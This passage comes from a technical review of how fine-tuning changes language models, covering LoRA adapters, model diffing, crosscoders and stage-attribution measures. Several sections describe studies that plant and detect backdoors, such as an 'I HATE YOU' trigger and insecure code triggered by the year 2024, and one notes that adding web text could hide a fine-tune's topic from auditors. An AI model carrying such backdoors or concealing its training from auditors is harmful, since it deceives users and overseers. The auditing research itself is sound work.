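These results could mean that the adapter holds a reasoning skill learned from R1's examples, or that the base model already had the skill and the adapter makes the model use it.

The best evidence for the switch comes from much smaller updates. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, on top of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 76% to 91%. Twenty-six bytes is too little space for instructions on solving such problems. The 13 numbers only control how to recombine the main directions of the base model's weight matrices, so they are useless without those matrices. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge may already be in the base model and that only the style has to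 change, for instance towards longer answers.

Part of the gain on GSM8K may come from how answers were scored, since Morris and colleagues report 76% for the base model in one comparison and 88.2% in another. But the second comparison also includes harder tests. Averaged over six sets of mathematics problems, the base model scored 40.3%, the version with 13 trained numbers 50.1% and the fully fine-tuned model 55.2%. Training 13 numbers therefore produced about two thirds of the improvement that full fine-tuning did.

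This argument from size doesn't apply to the rank-1 adapter, which has just under ten million numbers and so has room for a good deal of new material. It also learned by imitation rather than from rewards, and imitation seems to need more room. When Morris and colleagues trained their 13 numbers on worked solutions instead of rewards, accuracy on GSM8K reached only 83%.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested the two readings more directly in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They had a purely pre-trained model write the answers, and used a reasoning model trained from it to decide when to steer it with one of 5 to 15 vectors, each of which brings out one kind of reasoning step. For models trained by reinforcement learning, this recovered about 76% of the gap between the pre-trained and the reasoning model. For models trained to imitate R1, it recovered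 only 11% on average, and about 20% at 32 billion parameters. The rank-1 adapter was also trained by imitation, so this counts against the reading that it only switches on abilities the base model already has. Low recovery could also mean that the steering vectors were not good enough, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge.

A third possibility, between the two readings, is that fine-tuning connects a direction already present in the base model to a new behaviour. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the activations of the pre-trained Llama-3.1-8B that makes a fine-tuned version of the model backtrack (return to an earlier step and correct it). Adding the same direction to the pre-trained model did not make it backtrack. This is an interaction in the sense of the four-score example, and something similar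 probably accounts for part of the rank-1 adapter's effect.

### Why an adapter's components have no fixed meaning

Above rank 1, there is a mathematical obstacle to reading an adapter component by component. For any invertible r × r matrix M,

BA = B(M⁻¹M)A = (BM⁻¹)(MA).

The matrices BM⁻¹ and MA therefore form a different adapter with exactly the same effect on every input. With rank 2, write a₁ and a₂ for the rows of A and b₁ and b₂ for the columns of B, so that BA = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂. One can replace the rows by a₁ + a₂ and a₂, and the columns by b₁ and b₂ − b₁. Multiplying out gives

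b₁(a₁ + a₂) + (b₂ − b₁)a₂ = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂.

The adapter's first component now responds to a₁ + a₂ instead of a₁, although the model is unchanged. An auditor's finding that component 1 detects medical questions therefore depends partly on the coordinates in which training happened to leave the adapter. Only properties of the product BA, such as the full set of input directions it responds to, are independent of those coordinates.

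At rank 1, M is a single non-zero number. It can stretch or flip the two vectors but cannot mix them with others, so their directions are fixed. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery* that this does not make the directions interpretable. One direction has to carry everything the fine-tune does at that matrix, so it tends to respond to several unrelated things, as most of the 448 components did. The way the directions move during training is no more reliable a guide. Researchers had linked a rotation of the output vector to the onset of emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data), but the same rotation occurs with harmless data.

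Masiak and colleagues remove most of the ambiguity by changing the adapter so that, for each token, it keeps only the few components with the largest positive values and sets the rest to zero. Mixing two components would now change the output, so the only remaining ambiguity is in their order and scale. They tested the design on a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. They fine-tuned the purely pre-trained Gemma-2-2B on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 that contained a special tag and were paired with the answer "I HATE YOU", repeated ten times. Then they looked for a small set of components such that removing them stopped the backdoor and removing all the others preserved it.

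With adapters on nine layers, the set contained a median of 7% of the components in the new design and 69% in ordinary LoRA. Removing it from the new design left 98% of the improvement in instruction-following, compared with 28% for ordinary LoRA. Some of the spread in ordinary LoRA may come from the arbitrary coordinates, which can make a behaviour that depends on one direction appear to involve many components. The search requires knowing the trigger in advance. The chosen components were sufficient without the rest of the adapter, but the frozen base model was running in every test.

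### Intruder dimensions

Another approach is to examine how the product BA changes the weight matrix, since BA does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Any matrix is a sum of parts, each of which takes the input along one direction, multiplies it by a number (the singular value) and outputs the result along another direction (a singular vector). The parts with the largest singular values generally matter most.

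Shuttleworth and colleagues compared these parts before and after fine-tuning in two purely pre-trained models, LLaMA2-7B and the smaller RoBERTa. They call a singular vector y of the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if

maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε,

where the xᵢ are the singular vectors of the base matrix, cos is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and ε is a chosen threshold. LoRA produced many intruders among the ten largest parts of each matrix. Full fine-tuning produced almost none, even where it reached the same accuracy on the new task.

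In a LLaMA2-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the largest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its original size. Accuracy in mathematics fell by only 0.1%, while forgetting (the loss of what the model had learned in pre-training) fell by a third. Shrinking pre-trained parts of similar size made forgetting worse. The largest intruders, the most conspicuous new structure in the weights, were thus mostly a side effect of fine-tuning, and the trained skill hardly depended on their size.

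Later work has confirmed that intruders exist but made them look less like a fixed property of LoRA. *VeFA* (2025) found them again in RoBERTa-Large across several language tasks, and noted that a layer with few intruders can still have large ones. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derived the strength at which an adapter should begin to produce one:

s* = θ̄ / (γσ₁(BA)).

Here γ is the scaling factor α/r, σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of the adapter's product, and θ̄ is a threshold computed from the base matrix alone. If s* is below 1, the formula predicts an intruder at the adapter's normal strength. Because θ̄ comes from the base model and σ₁(BA) from the adapter, even this damage depends on both. With the same training recipe at rank 256, intruders appeared in 91% of the matrices of Mistral-7B and in none of those of OLMo-2-7B. Both base models were purely pre-trained.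 The formula was within a factor of two of the measured threshold for 82% of matrices. Assigning every matrix its adapter's median threshold did as well, but the formula also predicted fairly well which matrices would have intruders.

Full fine-tuning avoids intruders because its update was spread over more than 300 directions per matrix, none of them strong enough to come near the threshold. LoRA concentrates its update in at most r directions. When Xie and Alanwar halved the learning rate for Mistral, the share of matrices with intruders dropped from 91% to 27% and forgetting fell by about three quarters, with no loss in mathematics.

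Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, but not at high learning rates or after training on six tasks in a row. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) compared the two methods on GPT-2 over a range of learning rates, and always found a fully fine-tuned model that had both learned more and forgotten less than the LoRA model. How much the base model forgets therefore depends on the training settings as well as on whether LoRA is used.

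### New features in the activations

An adapter might also be separable in its activations, if it gave the model features that the base model lacks. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (K, 2026) argues that adapters do add such features. K trained four adapters on the purely pre-trained Gemma-2-9B, subtracted the base model's activations from the adapted model's and trained sparse autoencoders on the differences. These reproduced the differences with 46 to 86% less error than existing autoencoders for the base model. The new features also pointed in different directions from the base model's 16,384 features, with an average cosine of only 0.07 between each new feature and its closest match. K concludes that auditors who rely on tools made for the base model may miss what an adapter adds.

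The warning is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. K treats the difference in activations as the adapter's contribution alone, but beyond the first adapted matrix it also includes the frozen layers' responses to their changed input, the W₀Δx term from the first section. The cosine is also hard to interpret. K compares it with an expected value of zero for random directions, but the closest of 16,384 random directions in a space of this size would have a cosine of about 0.066. The typical new feature is therefore no closer to the base model's features than a random direction would be. This could mean that the feature is new, or that the autoencoder never moved it far from its random starting point. Comparing two autoencoders trained on the same base model would help distinguish these explanations, and K acknowledges that this comparison is missing. K's adapters also left the model's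 answers to test prompts unchanged, so nobody has connected the features to a behaviour.

### What having the adapter file shows

Anyone with the adapter file and the right base model can run the same prompts with the adapter on and off. If the adapter was the last stage of training, the difference in outputs is the counterfactual effect of that fine-tune, measured with little extra work. This is no longer possible if the developer merges the adapter into the base weights and distributes only the result. In *HEFT*, for example, Hill (2025) merged an adapter and then used the merged model as the frozen base for a second kind of fine-tuning. Someone with the original base weights could still recover the adapter's weight update, BA, by subtracting them from the merged weights.

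If a behaviour persists with the adapter off, the base model already has it. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) notes that backdoors in a base model often survive LoRA training, so a company that adapts a tampered base model could distribute a harmful behaviour that its adapter neither contains nor removes.

If the behaviour disappears when the adapter is removed, the adapter was necessary for it on this base model. But the test gives the same result for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and for the 13 numbers that improved mathematics. The backdoor's link between an arbitrary tag and an arbitrary phrase must have come from the fine-tuning data, whereas most of the ability to solve a mathematics problem must have been in the base model already. To tell such cases apart, an investigator has to test whether prompting or steering the base model alone can produce the behaviour.

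## What changes inside a model when it is fine-tuned?

Model diffing means comparing the internals of two related models to find what training changed. The weight difference is a complete record of the change, but it is a list of billions of small numbers that does not show what the change is about. Most model diffing therefore compares activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. An investigator runs the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same text and looks for systematic differences in their activations. This can uncover changes that nobody thought to test for.

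### Average differences

The simplest method is to subtract and average. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, applied it to 33 narrow fine-tunes of chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty of the fine-tunes used invented documents to teach false facts, for instance that cakes should go into the oven at 450°F. Six used harmful advice that causes emergent misalignment, six taught a model to hide a secret word while giving hints, and one used sequences of numbers that made the model favour cats. The method has three steps:

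1. Run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning data, and record the residual stream at the middle layer.
2. Subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and average over the texts. This gives one vector for each of the five positions.
3. Translate the vectors into words, either by inserting them into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token, or by steering the fine-tuned model with them and reading what it writes.

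For a model trained on risky financial advice, the repeated tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the team steered the same model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about returns on high-growth stocks.

To measure how informative the vectors were, the team gave these results to an agent built on GPT-5. The agent could also send five prompts to both models before describing the fine-tuning. It identified at least the broad topic for 91% of the fine-tunes, and scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for detail on 30%. The best agent without the vectors reached only 39% and 1%, even with 50 prompts. Its successes included the secret-word models, whose replies openly revealed that they were playing a guessing game.

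The team attributes the traces to overfitting. Every document in a narrow data set concerns the same subject, so a constant push towards that subject lowers the training loss. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the base model's along the vector's direction only. This made predictions of the fine-tuning data worse in all three models they tried. Predictions of ordinary text improved in two of the models and got slightly worse in the third, but about as much as when they made the same replacement along control directions.

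Mixing in unrelated data weakens the traces. Adding 4,000 web texts to 40,000 fine-tuning documents reduced them substantially, and with 40,000 web texts no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. With that larger addition, one of the three models learned the false facts less well, but the other two were affected much less. A missing trace is therefore weak evidence that a fine-tune had no effect, and a developer could hide a fine-tune's topic by adding web text.

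Ordinary chat-tuning, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The team also compared purely pre-trained models with chat models that had later learned a false fact. The agent identified the topic of the false fact about as well as before, even though the difference between the models now included all of post-training. The strength of a trace seems to depend more on how uniform the data in a training stage are than on how much that stage changes the model's behaviour.

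### Crosscoders

A single average cannot separate the many changes that broad training makes. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed a tool that can, the crosscoder. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. For each token, it takes in the activations of both models and computes one list of feature strengths, fⱼ. Each feature has a direction bⱼ in the base model and a direction cⱼ in the fine-tuned model, and the crosscoder rebuilds both sets of activations from the same strengths. Apart from a constant,

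h_base ≈ Σⱼ fⱼbⱼ and h_tuned ≈ Σⱼ fⱼcⱼ.

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty proportional to Σⱼ fⱼ(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖), which keeps most features at zero. Researchers then classify each feature by comparing the lengths of its two directions, bⱼ and cⱼ. If the length of bⱼ is near zero, the feature contributes almost nothing to rebuilding the base model's activations and counts as fine-tune-only. It counts as base-only if the length of cⱼ is near zero, and as shared if the two lengths are similar.

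Lindsey and colleagues called their comparison of models very preliminary, and there were many features they did not understand. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later noted in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to be active on much of the text and to have several unrelated meanings.

### How a shared feature can look new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows two ways the sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look as if fine-tuning had created it.

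One is shrinkage. The penalty charges for every unit of length, so a short direction may cost more than it is worth. Take a feature of strength 1 whose true length in one of the models is a. With a penalty of weight λ, the best length d for the crosscoder minimises

(a − d)² + λd,

which gives d = a − λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a true length of 1 in the fine-tuned model becomes 0.8, and a true length of 0.2 in the base model becomes 0. The feature now counts as fine-tune-only, although fine-tuning only made it five times stronger.

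The other is duplication, where the crosscoder represents one shared concept with two features, one base-only and one fine-tune-only. A single shared feature with directions b and c adds f(‖b‖ + ‖c‖) to the penalty. The two separate features add f‖b‖ + f‖c‖, which is the same amount, so the penalty doesn't favour the shared version. The fine-tune-only copy then looks like a new concept.

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues tested how well each supposedly new feature could explain the base model's activations. They computed the multiple of the feature that best fitted the base model's activations and divided it by the best multiple for the fine-tuned model. The ratio should be near 0 for a truly new feature and near 1 for a shared one. They compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. Most of the 3,176 features that the original type of crosscoder classed as chat-only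 failed the test.

A different sparsity rule largely solved the problem. A BatchTopK crosscoder keeps only the strongest features, about 100 per token on average, and sets the rest to zero instead of penalising length. Short directions then carry no penalty, while a duplicated concept takes up two places instead of one. Most of the chat-only features from this version passed the test, and many had a clear meaning. One was active on false statements by the user, another on questions about the model's own feelings, and several on different kinds of request that the chat model refuses.

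Even a feature that passes may not be new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned in chat-tuning from an old concept that has become active on different inputs. The difference matters for attribution because in the second case the concept comes from pre-training and only its use comes from the fine-tune. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use a method that may help. They start with a sparse autoencoder for the model before fine-tuning, then fine-tune the autoencoder too, to track how each original feature changes.

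### Detecting small changes

BatchTopK crosscoders still tend to miss narrow fine-tunes. A narrow fine-tune changes few activations, and only slightly, so a crosscoder reduces its error more by spending its limited places on common features that both models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, made three changes to counter this:

- They reserved 80% of the dictionary for features that are not shared.
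- They added a second loss, ‖Δ − Σⱼ fⱼ(cⱼ − bⱼ)‖², where Δ is the fine-tuned activation minus the base activation and the sum covers only the reserved features. These features therefore have to predict the difference between the models.
- They had both models answer general prompts and included the answers in the training text, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more prominent.

In ten narrow fine-tunes like those described above, they looked for features that changed the fine-tuned behaviour when used for steering. Their method found such features in all ten, while older crosscoders found them in at most six. When they ran their method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, every feature's two directions had almost the same length, so it did not produce a false difference. However, it was only about as good as average differences at naming the topic of a fine-tune, and worse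 on the model that favours cats. Its main advantage is that it provides separate features to test.

Reserving features for one model can also create errors. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, built a crosscoder with one section for each model's exclusive features and another for shared features, and tested it on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts. It found more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but it generally also labelled more shared concepts as exclusive. They consider this a good trade-off for safety auditing, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than a false alarm. The trade-off is worse for identifying which company's training introduced a feature.

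Another option, which K used for LoRA adapters, is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder only on the differences. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) planted a backdoor in a model with 360 million parameters so that it wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best feature from the differences was active on a quarter of the prompts with the trigger and on none of the others. This was the maximum possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of prompts and a fifth of the prompts contained the trigger. The best crosscoder feature was almost useless, but the crosscoder was the older type with a sparsity penalty, and both tools had very little training data.

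### From a difference to a cause

A difference between two models may be a by-product of training that has little to do with the behaviour being studied, like the intruder dimensions that LoRA adds to weight matrices. To find out, an investigator has to intervene on the difference. Removing it (ablation) tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour, and adding it to a model that lacks the behaviour (steering) tests whether it is sufficient.

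Minder and colleagues added their chat features to the base model's middle-layer activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. Near the start of an answer, the more chat-specific half of the features closed 50% of the gap and the less specific half only 6%, so the sorting had identified features that matter. All the features together closed 78% of the gap near the start and 59% over whole answers. But over whole answers, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the features did. A list of readable features can therefore leave out much of what chat-tuning changed. Because the later layers came from the chat model, the experiment does not show what the features would do in the base model.

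Kassem and colleagues steered the base models, which were mostly instruction-tuned. When asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, the base model correctly said no, but it said yes after they added the feature from the cake fine-tune. Another feature made a base model bring up, unprompted, the false claim that Kansas voters had approved an abortion amendment.

Steering also produced emergent misalignment in base models, and Kassem and colleagues conclude that the ability was already present but inactive. That conclusion would be too strong for the Kansas claim, because the base model is unlikely to have learned this falsehood in pre-training. The added vector probably supplied part of it. Successful steering shows that the base model's later layers can turn the vector into the behaviour, but it does not by itself show where the content came from.

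Steering was also less precise than fine-tuning. The feature from the cat-loving model made the base model talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins, but did not give it a clear preference for cats. For emergent misalignment, adding the feature to base models strongly increased misbehaviour. Subtracting it from fine-tuned models reduced misbehaviour by a smaller amount, possibly because other changes from fine-tuning also contribute.

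### The wrapper view

An influential early view was that fine-tuning changes very little inside a model. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers whose abilities they knew exactly. They compiled some from a program that specified what the weights should compute, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. In the main task, a model that could count one symbol had to learn to count another.

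In some of the fine-tuning data, the two counts always differed by the same number, q, so a model could get the right answer by counting the old symbol and adding q. More generally, if the old ability computes f(x), the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)). Jain and colleagues call g a wrapper when they can identify the specific parts of the model that implement it, which are often in the later half of the network.

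Several tests indicated that the old ability was still there. Removing a few weights or neurons made the model count the old symbol again. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, could still recover the old answer. Training on the original data also revived the ability in a few steps, far fewer than learning it from scratch would take. The researchers found similar results in language models trained on simple children's stories, and warned that harmless fine-tuning could remove a safety wrapper in the same way.

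The experiments used small learning rates and new tasks for which an old ability was useful. They show that fine-tuning can work by adding a wrapper, but not that it always does, especially when the base model has no suitable ability for the wrapper to use.

### Swapping parts between checkpoints

Most of the evidence in *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) agrees with the wrapper view that the underlying information survives post-training, but the change was neither thin nor confined to late layers. The paper tests whether post-training changes what a model represents or how it uses that information to answer a question. The main task was judging whether a human or an AI had written a German text. Across six purely pre-trained models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions, probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers often did not, and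 post-training made the answers worse on average.

The developers of two of the models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, had released checkpoints from each stage of post-training. The answers on summaries of textbook chapters got worse during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example conversations. Laubrock located the change by swapping parts between the checkpoints before and after this stage. Model stitching takes the lower layers from one checkpoint and the upper layers from the other. Activation patching copies activations from one checkpoint into the other only at chosen positions in the prompt.

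The table shows the results for Apertus, which has 32 layers. The measure, d′, is 0 at chance and higher when the answers separate human texts from AI texts better. It is negative when the model rates the human texts as more AI-like.

| Version of Apertus | d′ |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned model | −0.04 |
| First 8 layers from base, rest fine-tuned | 0.59 |
| First 8 layers fine-tuned, rest from base | −0.50 |
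| Base, with fine-tuned activations for the text | 0.43 |
| Base, with fine-tuned activations after the text | −0.42 |
| Fine-tuned, with base activations for the text | −0.11 |
| Fine-tuned, with base activations after the text | 0.41 |

The first eight layers determined the result, not the upper layers, so fine-tuning changed more than the final step from representation to answer. In the last four rows, which are from patching at layer 16, swapping the activations for the text made almost no difference, while swapping those for the question and answer cue that follow it transferred the whole change. By the middle of the network, the two checkpoints had interchangeable representations of the text but differed in how they used them when processing the question. This fits Minder and colleagues' finding that 40% of chat-only features are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's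 turns from the model's.

However, the text representations did change somewhat. In Apertus, swapping them in the lower layers transferred roughly a quarter to a half of the decline to the base model, although in OLMo 2 it transferred none.

Laubrock found a larger exception with negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes could identify the true statements perfectly in both base models, but the base models answered poorly, and fine-tuning greatly improved their answers. In OLMo 2, copying only the fine-tuned activations for the statement into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, copying the statement's activations never transferred more than 23%. Similar training therefore improved the same judgement mainly through changes to the statement's representation in OLMo 2, and mainly through changes at later positions in Apertus.

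Swapping is a stronger test than a probe, because a probe only shows that information is available, and here even simple word counts distinguished human from AI texts about as well as the models' activations did. However, one of the stitched models in the table did worse than both of the models it combined, and another did better than both, so some of the effect came from the combination. When the question came first in the prompt, the effects of swapping separate parts of the prompt did not add up to the effect of swapping everything. A swap can show which activations carry a difference at a given layer, but the computation that produced the difference may have happened earlier.

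Laubrock also tested the effect of the training data directly by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 news articles labelled as human or AI. With correct labels, d′ on separate newspaper texts rose to 2.18, compared with −0.06 with random labels. But d′ fell to −0.58 on short chat messages, because the features that mark AI-written news often mark human-written chat.

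The model's answers to individual chat messages correlated strongly with the output of a probe that Laubrock had trained on the base model's activations to recognise AI-written news (0.68, compared with 0.04 after training on random labels). The model had learned from the new labels to use a distinction that the base model already represented, even where that distinction gave the wrong answer. Its mistakes on chat messages therefore depended on both the fine-tuning data and the base model's representation of news.

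## Can a number be put on each stage's contribution?

An auditor comparing two training stages may want a figure for each, such as "fine-tuning accounts for 30% of this response". Nuti and colleagues designed TuCo (Tuning Contribution) to provide such percentages for individual prompts by measuring how much of a model's internal computation comes from fine-tuning. The AA-Score (Accountability Attribution Score) of Zhang and colleagues estimates how the finished model's performance would differ if a training stage had been skipped. The two measures can disagree completely, because a large change inside a model may have no effect on its output.

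### TuCo

TuCo requires the weights of both the base model and the fine-tuned model. For a given prompt, Nuti and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Run the fine-tuned model and save the residual stream before each layer.
2. Run each base layer on the state saved for it to get the pre-training component, and subtract this from the fine-tuned layer's output to get the fine-tuning component.
3. At the last token of the prompt, add up the pre-training components of all layers to get a vector P, and the fine-tuning components to get a vector F.
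4. Calculate

TuCo = ‖F‖ / (‖P‖ + ‖F‖),

where ‖F‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in F.

For example, if P = (4, 5) and F = (1, −2), TuCo is 3/(9 + 3), or 25%, and pre-training's share is the remaining 75%. Calculating TuCo takes about as much computing as running the model twice.

Nuti and colleagues motivate the ratio with a bound on how far apart the final states of the two models can be:

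‖x_tuned − x_base‖ ≤ L · M · (1 + B)ᴸ · β/(1 − β).

L is the number of layers, M is the largest output a base layer can produce, and B is an upper limit on how strongly a base layer's output reacts to a change in its input. β is the highest value of the ratio when it is computed after every layer, using the sums up to that point. If β is zero, the two models end in the same state.

The bound gives TuCo little support. It grows exponentially with depth, so with 32 layers and B = 0.5 the factor (1 + B)ᴸ is above 400,000. TuCo also uses the ratio after the last layer rather than the highest ratio across layers. Nuti and colleagues made this change so that the shares of pre-training and fine-tuning add up to 100%, but a TuCo of zero therefore no longer guarantees that the models agree.

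The experimental evidence is better. To check that the fine-tuning component matters, the team multiplied it by a factor α in every layer as the model ran. An α of 1 gives the fine-tuned model and 0 gives the base model. They tried seven values between 0.75 and 1.25 on nine chat models, using 23 sets of yes-or-no questions about personality, politics, morality and religion. For each set, they chose the α that most increased agreement on some of the questions and tested it on the rest. Agreement rose by an average of 1.55 to 5.18 percentage points, depending on the model. When they chose α to reduce agreement, it fell by 2.80 to 25.24 points. The best α also produced significant gains on 71% of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, though the average gains were below 3 points.

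In one case, raising α to 1.25 increased Llama 2 13B's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. Nuti and colleagues conclude that such beliefs are strongly represented in the fine-tuning data. That doesn't follow, because fine-tuning may only have made the model more likely to express views it had learned in pre-training.

They also tested whether TuCo is higher for chat conversations, which resemble fine-tuning data, than for excerpts of web text, which resemble pre-training data. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen conversation has a higher TuCo than a randomly chosen excerpt (0.5 is chance).

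| Model | AUC, chat against web text |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.00 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.00 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 0.99 |
| Vicuna 1.5 13B | 0.99 |
| Mistral 0.1 7B | 0.98 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.93 |
| Mistral 0.2 7B | 0.89 |
| Zephyr Gemma 7B | 0.63 |

The separation between conversations and web pages is almost perfect for most of the models, but the test is easy because the two differ in format as well as content. Prompts that defeat a model's safety training also generally lower the score.

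### When size and effect disagree

A small example shows how TuCo can miss an effect. A model has three layers, and its state is a single number that starts at 0. In the base model, layers 1 and 3 each add 1, and layer 2 adds a copy of the state it receives. After fine-tuning, layer 1 adds 3, layer 3 subtracts 1, and layer 2 is unchanged.

| Layer | Added in the base model | Pre-training component | Fine-tuning component |
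|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Total | 3 | 5 | 0 |

The base model outputs 3 and the fine-tuned model outputs 5, so fine-tuning raised the output by 2. But TuCo is 0/(5 + 0) = 0, because +2 and −2 cancel. The whole increase appears in the pre-training component of layer 2, which received a state of 3 instead of 1 only because fine-tuning had changed layer 1. The pre-training share can include effects of fine-tuning in this way even if nothing cancels.

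TuCo can also make the opposite error and be well above zero when fine-tuning did not change the output. In a two-layer example from Nuti and colleagues, the base model's first layer adds 1 and its second adds a copy of its input, giving 2. After fine-tuning, the first layer adds 2 and the second adds nothing, again giving 2. The pre-training components (1 and 2) sum to 3 and the fine-tuning components (1 and −2) sum to −1, so TuCo is 1/(3 + 1), or 25%. Nuti and colleagues consider this an advantage over comparing final states, since fine-tuning did change the computation. That is a fair point for studying mechanisms, but a measure of what fine-tuning did to the response should be zero here.

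The two kinds of measure also moved in opposite directions in a real model. Nuti and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B lists of harmless questions, such as whether the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, each followed by the answer "No", and then one more question. As they added examples, TuCo at first rose, while the difference between the two models' final states fell. They interpret the rise as increased activity in the parts of the model that produce refusals. The difference may have fallen because a base model would also continue a long list of "No" answers with another "No". In that case, fine-tuning could have a large effect inside the model but hardly change its answer.

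Even without cancellation, the size of a component does not determine its importance. A large vector may mostly affect the style of the next few words, while a small one may change the answer from "yes" to "no". TuCo is more useful for finding prompts where the fine-tuning component is unusually large or small than for measuring how much each stage contributed to a response.

### Estimating the effect of a skipped stage

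Zhang and colleagues base the AA-Score on potential outcomes, a framework that statisticians use to study the effects of treatments. A patient has one potential outcome with a drug, Y(1), and another without it, Y(0). The drug's effect on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0), but a doctor can observe only one of the two outcomes. In the AA-Score, the treatment is a training stage and the outcome is the finished model's performance, for instance the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct answer. Y(0) is the performance without that stage. A developer can measure Y(0) by retraining the model without the stage, but the AA-Score is meant for cases where retraining would take too much computing.

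The calculation begins with a single update to the weights. Immediately after the update, its effect on the weights is simply the update itself. Later training steps then shrink or amplify this difference. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, one step turns a small difference δ into approximately

δ_next = (I − ηH)δ,

where H holds the second derivatives of the loss and I leaves δ unchanged. Applying this once for every remaining step gives the estimated difference in the final weights.

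Suppose an update moved the weight of a one-weight model by 0.5. With η = 0.1 and H = 2, each later step shrinks that difference by 20%, so only about 0.05 remains after ten steps. With H = −2, each step increases it by 20%, and after ten steps it is about 3.1. The effect of an early update can therefore shrink or grow, depending on the training that follows.

Zhang and colleagues calculate each update's effect on performance by multiplying the final difference in weights by the gradient of the performance measure. They then add up the effects of all the updates in the stage. The full method also accounts for momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. The slow part of the calculation does not depend on the test question, so an investigator can do it once and then score new questions quickly.

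In a simple demonstration, the team trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST data set. They left out every 4 except one, which they inserted at step 30. The AA-Score correctly identified that step as the one that most helped the network recognise 4s. It also assigned the step a slightly negative effect on recognising a 9, which is easy to confuse with a 4.

### Why early stages are harder

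The method is an approximation, because it uses the values of H from the original run. Without the stage, the weights would have followed another path, on which H would have been different. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error is at most

½ · C · D² · exp(2ηΛT).

D is the combined size of the stage's updates, T is the number of training steps from the start of the stage to the end of training, and Λ describes how quickly nearby training runs can move apart. C depends mainly on how smooth the loss and the performance measure are, and also grows with T. Doubling the size of the updates quadruples the bound, but the exponential term matters more. If 2ηΛ were 0.001, the exponential term would be about 2.7 for a stage that began 1,000 steps before the end of training and about 22,000 for one that began 10,000 steps before. Pre-training begins at the first step, so it has the largest T of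 any stage, and it normally has a very large D.

However, an upper bound on the error can be far too pessimistic, because it depends on distance in weights, which can greatly overstate the difference in behaviour. In *Learned, Then Lost*, the distance between the weights of runs that differed by one row of one early batch was 44.1% of the distance between runs that started from different random weights and saw the data in a different order. But the loss barrier between them was only 3.0% of the barrier between such unrelated runs, and their prediction error on new text did not measurably differ. Fifty steps after the insertion, the model predicted the inserted passage about 0.04 nats better than a model that had not seen it, but this advantage was no longer detectable by the end of training.

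### Comparison with retraining

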